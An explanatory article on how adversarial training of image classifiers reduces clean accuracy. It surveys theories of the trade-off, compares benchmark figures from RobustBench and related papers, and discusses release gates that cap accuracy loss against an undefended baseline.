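# Clean accuracy loss in adversarial training and its use as a release test for AI updates

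## What are adversarial training, clean accuracy and a validation gate?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an algorithm repeatedly alters the model's inputs to make it fail, and the model learns from the altered inputs. This usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on unaltered inputs. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. A developer can limit the loss of clean accuracy with a validation gate, which is a release rule set in advance. For example, the developer might release the adversarially trained model only if its clean accuracy is no more than two percentage points below that of the same model trained without the defence.

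Most of the research is on image classifiers, which are programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The basic ideas are also easiest to explain with them.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a model give a wrong output. With images, the change can be too small for a person to see. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains why such small changes can work, using a linear model that scores an image by multiplying each colour value by a weight and adding up the results, $w^\top x$. An attacker who can change every value by at most $\epsilon$ can shift the score by up to $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, which is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Even a thumbnail has thousands of colour values, so thousands of invisible changes that move the score in the same direction can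 add up to a large shift. Neural networks are not linear, but they often behave almost linearly close to a given image.

A claim that a model is robust means little without a description of the attacks it is robust against. An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Researchers therefore state a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) breaks down into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to cause any error or a specific one, such as getting a malicious program past a malware detector. Researchers usually make the pessimistic assumption that the attacker has a full copy of the model and knows how the defence works.

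For images, the capability is usually a limit on how much each colour value may change, called an $\ell_\infty$ limit. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each one by at most 8. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs, and 4/255 for the larger pictures of ImageNet. These limits are small enough that the correct label should stay the same.

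Real attackers do not respect such limits. A malware author can rewrite as much of a program as they like, as long as it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the small-change threat model matches real threats poorly, but argue that a model which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks.

### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small, the loss $L$ being a number that measures how wrong the model is on an input $x$ with correct label $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that problem:

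$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

In this formula, the worst-case loss for each input is the largest loss that any alteration $\delta$ in the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ can produce. Training chooses the parameters that minimize the average of this worst-case loss over the data $\mathcal{D}$. Theorists still start from this objective when they ask whether a model must lose accuracy to become robust, as Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) do in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*.

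Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation. The crudest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the full permitted size in the direction that raises the loss. The standard choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps and corrects itself on the way:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

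Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the allowed region back to its edge. The word "descent" in the name is a little confusing because the attack increases the loss, which is the same as descending the negative of the loss.

In each training step on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of size 2, with a limit of 8. If a colour value in a training image is 100, the attack may move it anywhere between 92 and 108. The attack can start at the clean value, but their version starts at a random point in the range, say 103. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. If raising this one keeps increasing the loss, 103 becomes 105, then 107, then 109, which is out of bounds, so the projection sets it to 108. The algorithm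 recomputes the gradient at every step because the other values have also moved, which may change the best direction. After seven steps, the altured image goes into the network with its original, correct label, and an ordinary gradient step changes the weights to lower the loss on it. Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so this training takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

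Danskin's theorem guarantees that updating the weights on the attacked image makes progress on the whole min-max problem if the attack has found the true worst case and the loss is smooth. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

The quality of the attack used in training matters greatly. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with FGSM at larger limits, the networks learned to handle that narrow kind of alteration but did poorly on natural images and had no resistance to PGD.

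### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is easy to measure by running the model on test inputs it did not train on and counting the correct answers. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right however an attacker alters them within the stated limits. The attacker may also leave an input unchanged, so a model's robust accuracy can never be higher than its clean accuracy.

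Robust accuracy is hard to measure exactly because checking every permitted alteration is computationally intractable in general, even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. A better attack may cause errors on some of those inputs, so the result is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. The same network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step PGD used in its training, and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

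Carlini and colleagues therefore warn against relying on FGSM alone, and against testing only with the attack used in training. Bouras, Korontanis and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps*, built an automated pipeline that hardens a handwritten-digit classifier with PGD training, but they tested the hardened model only with FGSM, so their robustness figures are probably too high.

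More steps do not always fix a weak attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and the usual loss function. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. A defence can cause this by accident if it multiplies the network's output scores by a large constant, which changes none of the network's decisions. The network then looks robust, but it is only hard to attack with that method. The general term for this is gradient masking.

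Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. A third, FAB, searches for the smallest alteration that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. A model counts as robust on an image only if it classifies the image correctly under all four attacks. On 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases. The variety of attacks mattered, since one model with a published robust accuracy of 31.4% still classified about 89% of images correctly under one PGD version and none under the other.

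AutoAttack is still the standard tool on RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), but it is best understood as a minimum test for a new defence, which is how Croce and Hein proposed it. The leaderboard excludes some kinds of model that AutoAttack cannot test reliably, such as those that behave randomly, and it invites outsiders to submit attacks tailored to a particular defence. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes reliable evaluation as still contested.

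### The validation gate in its simplest form

To measure how much a defence lowered clean accuracy, a reader needs the clean accuracy of the undefended baseline, which is the same model trained on the same data without the defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the example of a paper that reports 84% for a defended model. Without a reference, a reader cannot tell whether the defence lowered clean accuracy by 2 points or 10.

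Papers rarely report a comparable undefended baseline, and substitutes can mislead. When Bunzel compared 98 defended CIFAR-10 models with the best undefended model available, the average gap in clean accuracy was 12.0 points, but it was 7.6 against undefended models of the same or a similar architecture. The reference figures for the second comparison still came from other people's training runs, and about half of the matches across the whole study were to a related architecture rather than the same one. A developer who plans to base a release decision on the gap would do better to train the baseline as well.

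The gate then needs very little. Train the model twice, with and without adversarial training. Run both versions on the same unaltered test inputs. Release the defended one only if

$$A_{\text{baseline}} - A_{\text{defended}} \le \tau,$$

where $A$ is clean accuracy and $\tau$ is the tolerance, the largest loss that the developer will accept, fixed before the test. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), which concerns systems that look up documents before answering, uses the same bare comparison as its "naive gate". Test scores vary by chance, so more careful gates add a statistical test.

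Mądry and colleagues' undefended network reached 95.2% clean accuracy and their defended one 87.3%, a loss of 7.9 percentage points. A gate with a 5-point tolerance would reject the defended network, and one with a 10-point tolerance would accept it. If the limit is written as "at most 8%", the network passes if that means percentage points but fails if it means a share of the original accuracy, because 7.9 is 8.3 per cent of 95.2. The same loss in points is a larger percentage of a lower baseline, so a fall from 50% to 45% is 5 points but 10 per cent. Bouras and colleagues' pipeline starts adversarial training when accuracy on incoming data falls by more than "5%" from a stored baseline, but they don't specify which measure they mean. Their rule decides when to begin a defence, so it is not a release gate. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) does specify the measure, allowing a repaired model to fall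 at most 5 points below the original, though the repair there removes backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone planted during training.

The undefended model would pass a clean-accuracy gate with a loss of zero, so the developer has to test robustness separately. Conversely, *TARE* (2026), also on backdoor defences, points out that destroying the model can satisfy a gate that checks only whether attacks succeed.

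Gates come mostly from work on software and model updates in general, which usually compares a candidate for release with the incumbent, the model now in use. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, fix the tolerance in advance, freeze the candidate, and run it and the incumbent on the same examples. If the candidate fails, the incumbent stays in place. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a similar working gate for a small language model. A new version may lose at most 2 points on a fixed set of general tasks and at most 5 on the test set of any earlier release, and an operator can roll back to the previous version afterwards. Neither work is about adversarial training, so applying such a gate to an adversarially trained model is an inference, though a small one, and results from one field need checking before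 anyone relies on them in the other.

The incumbent may not be the undefended baseline, and whether an update passes the gate can depend on which of the two it is compared with. Suppose the model in service has a clean accuracy of 88%. The developer gathers more data and trains two successors, an undefended one that reaches 94% and a defended one that reaches 90%. Users will see an improvement if the defended model is released, because it is 2 points more accurate than the incumbent. However, the defence reduced accuracy by 4 points relative to the undefended baseline, so a gate that allows a loss of at most 3 points from that baseline would reject the defended model.

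## Why does adversarial training lower clean accuracy?

If an adversarially trained model fails the release test for clean accuracy by a few points, more data or a larger network might recover the loss, or the loss might be unavoidable however the model is trained. Researchers disagree about which is true because they disagree about the cause. Some think the conflict between accuracy and robustness lies in the data itself. Others blame too few training examples, or models that are too simple to be both robust and accurate. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

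### Useful but fragile features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a small artificial problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d+1$ features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

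The first feature is reliable. If $p$ is 0.95, a classifier that simply copies it is right 95% of the time. The other features are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean leans towards the label by only $\eta$. Take $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. A single weak feature then has the same sign as the label 51.2% of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss. But averaging 10,000 of them shrinks the noise by a factor of 100, and the average has the right sign with probability

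$$\Pr\big[\mathcal{N}(\eta,\,1/d) > 0\big] = \Phi(\eta\sqrt{d}) = \Phi(3) \approx 99.9\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on clean data, so it leads to a classifier that uses the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06, cannot flip the sign of the reliable feature, which is $+1$ or $-1$. But the attacker can shift each weak feature by 0.06 against the label. This moves their mean from 0.03 in the label's direction to 0.03 in the opposite direction, so their average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The classifier that copies the reliable feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. In this example, robustness lowers clean accuracy by 4.9 percentage points.

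A compromise between the two classifiers does not help much. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker who can change each feature by $2\eta$ or more. With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

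The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which the reliable feature and the weak ones disagree. In clean data this happens when the reliable feature is wrong, which is 5% of the time. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can afford errors on only 1% of all inputs, so it has to side with the weak features in at least four fifths of these cases. The attack reverses the weak features, and now 95% of inputs show a disagreement in which the reliable feature is right. These inputs have exactly the same distribution as the clean ones with a wrong reliable feature, so the classifier sides with the weak features just as often as before, and this time it is wrong. It gets at most a fifth of the 95% right, which is 19%. (In the remaining 5% of attacked inputs, all the evidence points to the wrong class.)

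More training data makes no difference to this bound, because it applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution perfectly.

The attack in this model may not be fair, because statistically it all but turns the input into a member of the other class. With the numbers above, an observer who knew the distribution would assign a typical attacked input to the wrong class at odds of more than three million to one, since 10,000 weak features outweigh one reliable one. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) similarly objects that the attack does not produce proper adversarial examples under that paper's definition, although it allows that other definitions may lead to other conclusions. With photographs, though, people decide what the correct label is, and a change of 8 levels in 255 does not change their answer. So the model applies to photographs only if they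 contain many statistical regularities that predict the label and that people do not use.

There is some evidence that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by making classifiers ignore features that are only weakly correlated with the label. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to very weakly correlated features, while an adversarially trained one ignored those below a certain threshold. They also produced a robust classifier without adversarial training by training only on the well-correlated features. As they added weaker features back, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

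Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ran a more informative experiment on CIFAR-10. They ranked the training images by how often a network misclassified them during training, then trained new networks on either the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest. Ordinary training reached similar clean accuracy on both sets, 78.5% with the easy images and 77.6% with the hard ones. Adversarial training reached 61.6% clean accuracy with the easy images but only 19.9% with the hard ones, where its robust accuracy was 8.7%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The hard images evidently contain plenty of information that ordinary training can use, but hardly any that remains useful under attack.

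In adversarial training on the full dataset, the network memorizes such images. Lee and colleagues found that it could correctly classify up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest images under attack if they were in its training set, and 0% if they were not. The hard images still help clean accuracy. Removing the hardest 10,000 lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7% and raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4%. Lee and colleagues explain this with a variant of the Tsipras model in which hard images have no reliable features. That probably overstates the case, since robust accuracy also began to fall once they removed more than about the hardest fifth of the images.

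The sharp division into one reliable feature and many weak ones is not essential either. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied classes whose features follow normal distributions with different means $\mu_i$ and variances $\lambda_i$, and an attacker who faces a limit on the total (Euclidean) size of the change. When the features vary independently, the best classifier for clean inputs gives feature $i$ the weight $\mu_i/\lambda_i$. The best classifier under attack gives it the weight

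$$\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i + \tau},$$

where $\tau$ is zero without an attacker and grows with the attack limit. Compare a feature with mean 0.1 and variance 0.001 to one with mean 1 and variance 1. The small, steady feature is excellent evidence on clean data, and its weight is 100 times that of the other. It is also easy to reverse, since a shift of 0.2 is enough. With $\tau = 1$ its weight falls to a fifth of the other's, and the classifier loses most of the benefit of its best evidence. If all features are equally noisy, both formulas give the same classifier apart from scale, and there is no conflict.

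Kumano studied in-context learners, which classify a new input from a few labelled examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. For simplified transformers, Kumano proved that the clean accuracy loss can persist even with unlimited training tasks and unlimited examples in the prompt. Adversarial training also lowered the clean accuracy of ordinary six-layer transformers on real images, from 77.4% to 67.0% on Tiny ImageNet and from 78.0% to 74.6% on Caltech-256, though the Caltech-256 difference is no larger than the variation between runs.

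### Natural error and boundary error

An attacker can make a classifier fail on an input for two reasons. Either the classifier was wrong about the input anyway, or it was right but the input lies so close to the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes, that an allowed alteration can carry it across. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wrote this as

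$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The robust error on the left is one minus robust accuracy. The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is one minus clean accuracy, and the boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but an attacker can push across the boundary. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, so its natural error was 12.7% and its boundary error was at least 41.5%.

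Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches between negative and positive at every interval of length $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows this pattern exactly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every input lies within $\epsilon$ of a boundary. A classifier that always answers "positive" is the most robust one in this example, but it is no better than guessing. It has no boundary and is wrong half the time, so both its errors are 50%.

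Their training method, TRADES, puts an explicit price on the boundary error. In the notation of later papers it minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \beta \max_{x'} L\big(f(x),\,f(x')\big)\Big],$$

where $x'$ ranges over the permitted alterations of $x$. (The original paper writes $1/\lambda$ for $\beta$.) The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second term is large when some alteration changes the network's output a lot, so it pushes the boundary away from the data. Unlike the loss of Mądry and colleagues, it compares the output on the altered image with the output on the clean image and not with the correct label, which means that unlabelled images can contribute to it.

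The weight $\beta$ controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 1 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points, from 91.3% to 87.0%, and accuracy under PGD rose by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised accuracy under PGD by only 6.0. A developer with a fixed tolerance for clean accuracy loss could therefore look for the largest $\beta$ that still passes the release test. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole range from 0.1 to 5.

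The split doesn't fully explain the loss of clean accuracy, though. The equation holds for every classifier, and it is consistent with the boundary error falling while the natural error stays the same. This can't happen with the stripes because the classes touch. But if the classes in real data are far enough apart, a boundary can lie well away from both.

### How far apart are the classes?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) looked for the closest pairs of images from different classes in four image datasets. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

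| Dataset | Attack limit | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

These figures exclude a handful of faulty images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, such as duplicates with conflicting labels. In CIFAR-10, even the closest two training images from different classes differ by about 54 levels out of 255 in at least one colour value, while the attacker can change each value by at most 8.

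They then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever different classes are at least $2r$ apart and the attacker can move an input by at most $r$. The classifier assigns each input to the class whose nearest member is closest:

$$g(x) = \arg\min_i\ \mathrm{dist}\big(x,\,\mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big),$$

where $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ is the set of all possible images in class $i$. A picture of a dog is at distance zero from the dogs and at least $2r$ from the cats. An alteration of size less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from the dogs and more than $r$ from the cats, so the answer does not change.

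This is a reply to Tsipras and colleagues. In their model the classes overlap, because normal distributions extend over all values and the reliable feature is sometimes wrong. Their bound also assumes an attacker who can move an input the full distance between the class means, whereas the usual attacks on images cover only a fraction of the distance between classes. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy on such images comes from current training methods and is not inherent.

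I find it a good reply to the claim that the loss is inevitable, but less useful for learning how to avoid the loss.

Building the classifier in the proof requires every possible image in each class, which nobody has. Separation is also a fairly weak condition in thousands of dimensions, because two pictures count as far apart if even one colour value differs enough. Two photographs of the same cat may well be further apart than the attack limit. The measurements also cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that closer pairs may exist in the wider population of images, though they must be rare if none turned up in the test sets.

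### Too little data

Adversarially trained networks do well on the clean images they trained on. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of its clean training images and 83.5% of the clean test images. An undefended network scored 100% and 93.8%. The two networks therefore differ almost entirely on new images, which suggests that the defended network learned something that generalizes badly. Dropout, a standard remedy for poor generalization that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the defended network's clean test accuracy to 85.2%.

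A shortage of data could produce this pattern. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed two classes that form round, noisy clouds in $d$ dimensions, with centres at $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$. They chose the amount of noise so that a single labelled example can train a classifier with at most 1% clean error. To get robust error that low under an attack limit of $\epsilon$, a learner needs a number of examples roughly proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, unless $\epsilon$ is very small. They also proved that no learning algorithm can reduce this number by more than a logarithmic factor.

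The linear classifier $w^\top x$ illustrates the reason. An attacker can shift its score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. If the learner has one example, the best guess at the weights is that example multiplied by its label, which equals the true direction plus a lot of noise. When the classifier scores a clean input, the noise in thousands of weights mostly cancels out. An attacker can prevent this by pushing each feature in whichever direction does harm, so every noisy weight adds to $\|w\|_1$. Averaging over $n$ examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, and with enough examples the attacker loses this advantage. Kumano found the same gap for in-context learners, which need one example in the prompt for ordinary prediction and on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ for robust prediction.

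This result explains why robust accuracy is hard to achieve, but not why clean accuracy should fall. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show how it can fall, with an example in which a perfect robust predictor exists and training on altered inputs still increases the clean error. A linear model predicts a number from three features. Suppose the true weights are $(4, 0, 1)$ and the only training input is $(0, 0, 1)$, with the correct answer 1. Many sets of weights fit this one example, and the learner picks the one with the lowest sum of squares, which is $(0, 0, 1)$. Its first weight is off by 4 and the other two are correct.

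Adding the input $(1, 1, 0)$, which represents an altered input, with its correct answer 4 changes the smallest weights that fit both examples to $(2, 2, 1)$. The first weight has improved and is off by only 2, but the second weight, which used to be right by luck, is now also off by 2. The overall effect depends on how much the features vary in practice. If the average square of the second feature is 10 and that of the first is 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the average squared error rises from 16 to 44. The extra example did harm even though it was correct and the true weights fit it perfectly. The two examples didn't fully determine the weights, and choosing the smallest ones that fit made the predictions worse.

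In general, the reduction in clean error from the extra examples is

$$v^\top \Sigma v + 2\,w^\top \Sigma v,$$

where $v$ is the part of the true weights that the extra examples newly determine, $w$ is the part that remains undetermined, and $\Sigma$ records how the features vary together. The first term is never negative. The second can be, and in the example above it is $-72$ against a first term of 44. Once the data determine all the weights, $w$ is zero and the harm disappears. The example concerns regression and not classification, but Raghunathan and colleagues found a matching pattern on CIFAR-10, where the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as they used more labelled images. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports the same narrowing in an artificial regression problem, and there unlabelled inputs removed most of the gap once an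 ordinarily trained model had supplied labels for them.

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they had very few training images, especially on MNIST, and lowered it only as the training set grew. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) proved in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* that more training data can raise a robust model's clean error. They studied two classes with normally distributed features and a linear loss function. Against a weak attacker, more data lowered the error. Against an attacker of medium strength, more data lowered the error, then raised it, then lowered it again. Against a strong attacker, the error rose almost from the start. Practical networks use other loss functions, so these results may not apply to them directly, but they show that a trend measured at one attack limit may not hold at a larger one.

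### Too simple a model

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, proposed that robust classifiers may exist but need to be more complex than the ones people train. In his first example, each of $n$ features equals the label $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49. The obvious classifier takes the sign of the features' sum. With 100,000 features, the sum averages about 2,000 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of only about 316, so the classifier is almost never wrong. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can move the sum by 50,000.

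No linear classifier avoids this problem. For those that simply add up some subset of the features, Nakkiran proved that

$$(\text{robust error}) + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

for some positive constant $\gamma$, so the robust error approaches 100% as the clean error approaches zero. A slightly more complex classifier avoids the conflict altogether. It first rounds every feature to $+1$ or $-1$ and then adds them up. The attacker can lower a 1 to 0.5, but it rounds back to 1, and the attack has no effect.

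Rounding works only because the features take two values. This may partly explain why MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, is such an easy case. Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a similar thresholding step to a network for MNIST gave it nearly the best robustness then available against moderately strong attacks.

Nakkiran's second example shows that the gap in complexity can be much larger. Each input contains a string of bits $z$, and its label is $g(z)$, where $g$ is a function that is extremely hard to compute. The input also contains this label in one extra feature, but the signal is so faint that an attacker can erase it. A classifier that uses this feature classifies every clean input correctly. A robust classifier has to compute $g$, which may take exponential time. Nakkiran does not expect to find such a function in nature, but notes that $g$ only needs to be too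 hard for the networks in use.

Raghunathan and colleagues object that a lack of capacity does not match what happens in practice, because deep networks can fit even random labels. Results from Yang and colleagues support this objection: their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of its training images correctly under attack. But a network can fit its training images by memorizing them, as the experiments with hard images showed, so a good fit does not prove that the network can represent a rule that is robust on new images.

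Recent theory addresses the opposite extreme, in which the classifier can take any shape. Morris and colleagues compared the decision boundary of the best classifier on clean data with that of the best classifier under attack. They proved that the distance between the two boundaries is at most proportional to $\epsilon$ if the clean boundary is smooth, and to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ if it has corners. The result requires the balance between the two classes to change clearly across the boundary. A small attack limit therefore moves the boundary only slightly when the classifier is flexible enough.

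This does not contradict the Tsipras model, in which the attack limit is chosen to be large enough to reverse the weak features. It also does not directly bound the loss that a gate measures. The accuracy lost from a small shift of the boundary depends on how many inputs lie near it, and the constant of proportionality can grow with the number of input values. Morris and colleagues also have a version for finite data, but it requires at least on the order of $\epsilon^{-1.5d}$ examples. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 colour values and a limit of 8/255, that number has thousands of digits.

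### Would more data or a larger model remove the loss?

If fragile features are the cause, neither more data nor a larger model will remove the loss, because these features help classify clean data and a robust classifier cannot rely on them. Only a weaker attacker or additional reliable features could remove the loss.

If the cause is too little data, the accuracy loss should shrink and eventually vanish as the training set grows. A larger model would not be enough by itself, because the harm in Raghunathan and colleagues' example comes from a model that is more flexible than the data can constrain. If the cause is instead that the model is too simple, a larger or better-designed model should remove the loss, but more data for the same model should not. Yang and colleagues' separation argument is consistent with both explanations, since it implies only that some classifier without the loss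 exists for the benchmark images.

Evidence from CIFAR-10 suggests that a shortage of data explains much of the accuracy loss. The defended networks fit their training images but fail on new ones, and their accuracy gap with undefended networks narrows as the training set grows. Yet the hard images in the same dataset show strong signs of containing fragile features. Both explanations could hold if more examples help a network find reliable features in most images, but some images have few such features. More data would then reduce the loss without removing it.

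## How much clean accuracy is lost, and what reduces the loss?

The usual historical reference is the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which lost 7.9 percentage points of clean accuracy. RobustBench lists a version of it with 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best network on that leaderboard now reaches 73.7% under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of 93.7%. Such a network's apparent loss of clean accuracy depends on the undefended network it is compared with.

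The table below shows how much this matters. Its RobustBench figures for CIFAR-10 are from 2 April 2026. Those for ImageNet are from the 22 May 2026 list that accompanies the RobustBench software on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. That list covers only models with public weights. Two other sources supply results for vision transformers (ViTs), networks that cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. Wu, Song and colleagues trained the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the table (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*). Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) allow a close comparison because they tested the same transformer before and after adversarial training (*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*).

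| Dataset, attack limit | Defended network | Undefended clean (%) | Defended clean (%) | Loss (points) | Robust (%) | Does the undefended baseline match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues (2018) | 95.2 | 87.3 | 7.9 | 45.8 (PGD, not AutoAttack) | Same architecture, same data |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-B, Wang, Ding and Wang | 96.3 | 85.0 | 11.2 | 41.2 | Same network before adversarial training |
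| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, top of RobustBench | 94.8 | 93.7 | 1.1 | 73.7 | Smaller network, without the 300 million generated images |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L, Wu and colleagues | 94.8 | 95.8 | −1.0 | 75.0 | Different architecture, without the generated images |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ViT-B, Wang, Ding and Wang | 86.1 | 64.1 | 22.0 | 22.6 | Same network before adversarial training |
| Tiny ImageNet, 8/255 | ViT-B, Wang, Ding and Wang | 80.9 | 58.8 | 22.1 | 14.9 | Same network before adversarial training |
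| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, list on PyPI | 76.5 | 64.0 | 12.5 | 35.0 | Same architecture, both trained on ImageNet |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, top of the list on PyPI | 76.5 | 78.6 | −2.1 | 59.7 | Different architecture; the list does not give the training data |

In the three rows with mismatched baselines, the loss is about one point or negative. The baseline in those rows is the only undefended network on the respective list, which is a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Both are old, fairly small designs. A release gate that used them would show almost no accuracy loss from the defence. The best undefended models that Bunzel found reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. Compared with those, the ViT-L loses 3.7 points and the Swin-L loses 12.4. Neither comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training, since the best undefended models also differ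 in architecture and often in data.

The matched rows show losses between 8 and 22 points. For the same type of network and the same attack limit, the losses on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are about twice as large as on CIFAR-10. Part of the reason may be that those two datasets have 500 training images per class, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000. Bunzel found the same order across many more models. Compared with undefended models of identical architecture, the average loss was 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, 8.5 on ImageNet and 7.9 on CIFAR-10. The average loss on CIFAR-10 was 4.0 points when the models were defended against a weaker attacker, with a limit of 0.5 on the total (Euclidean) size of the change.

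### Choosing another point on the curve

Most training methods have a setting that trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. Plotting the two accuracies for every value of the setting gives a curve. Some remedies for the loss of clean accuracy only move the model to a different point on this curve. Others shift the whole curve, so a developer can get more clean accuracy at the same robust accuracy.

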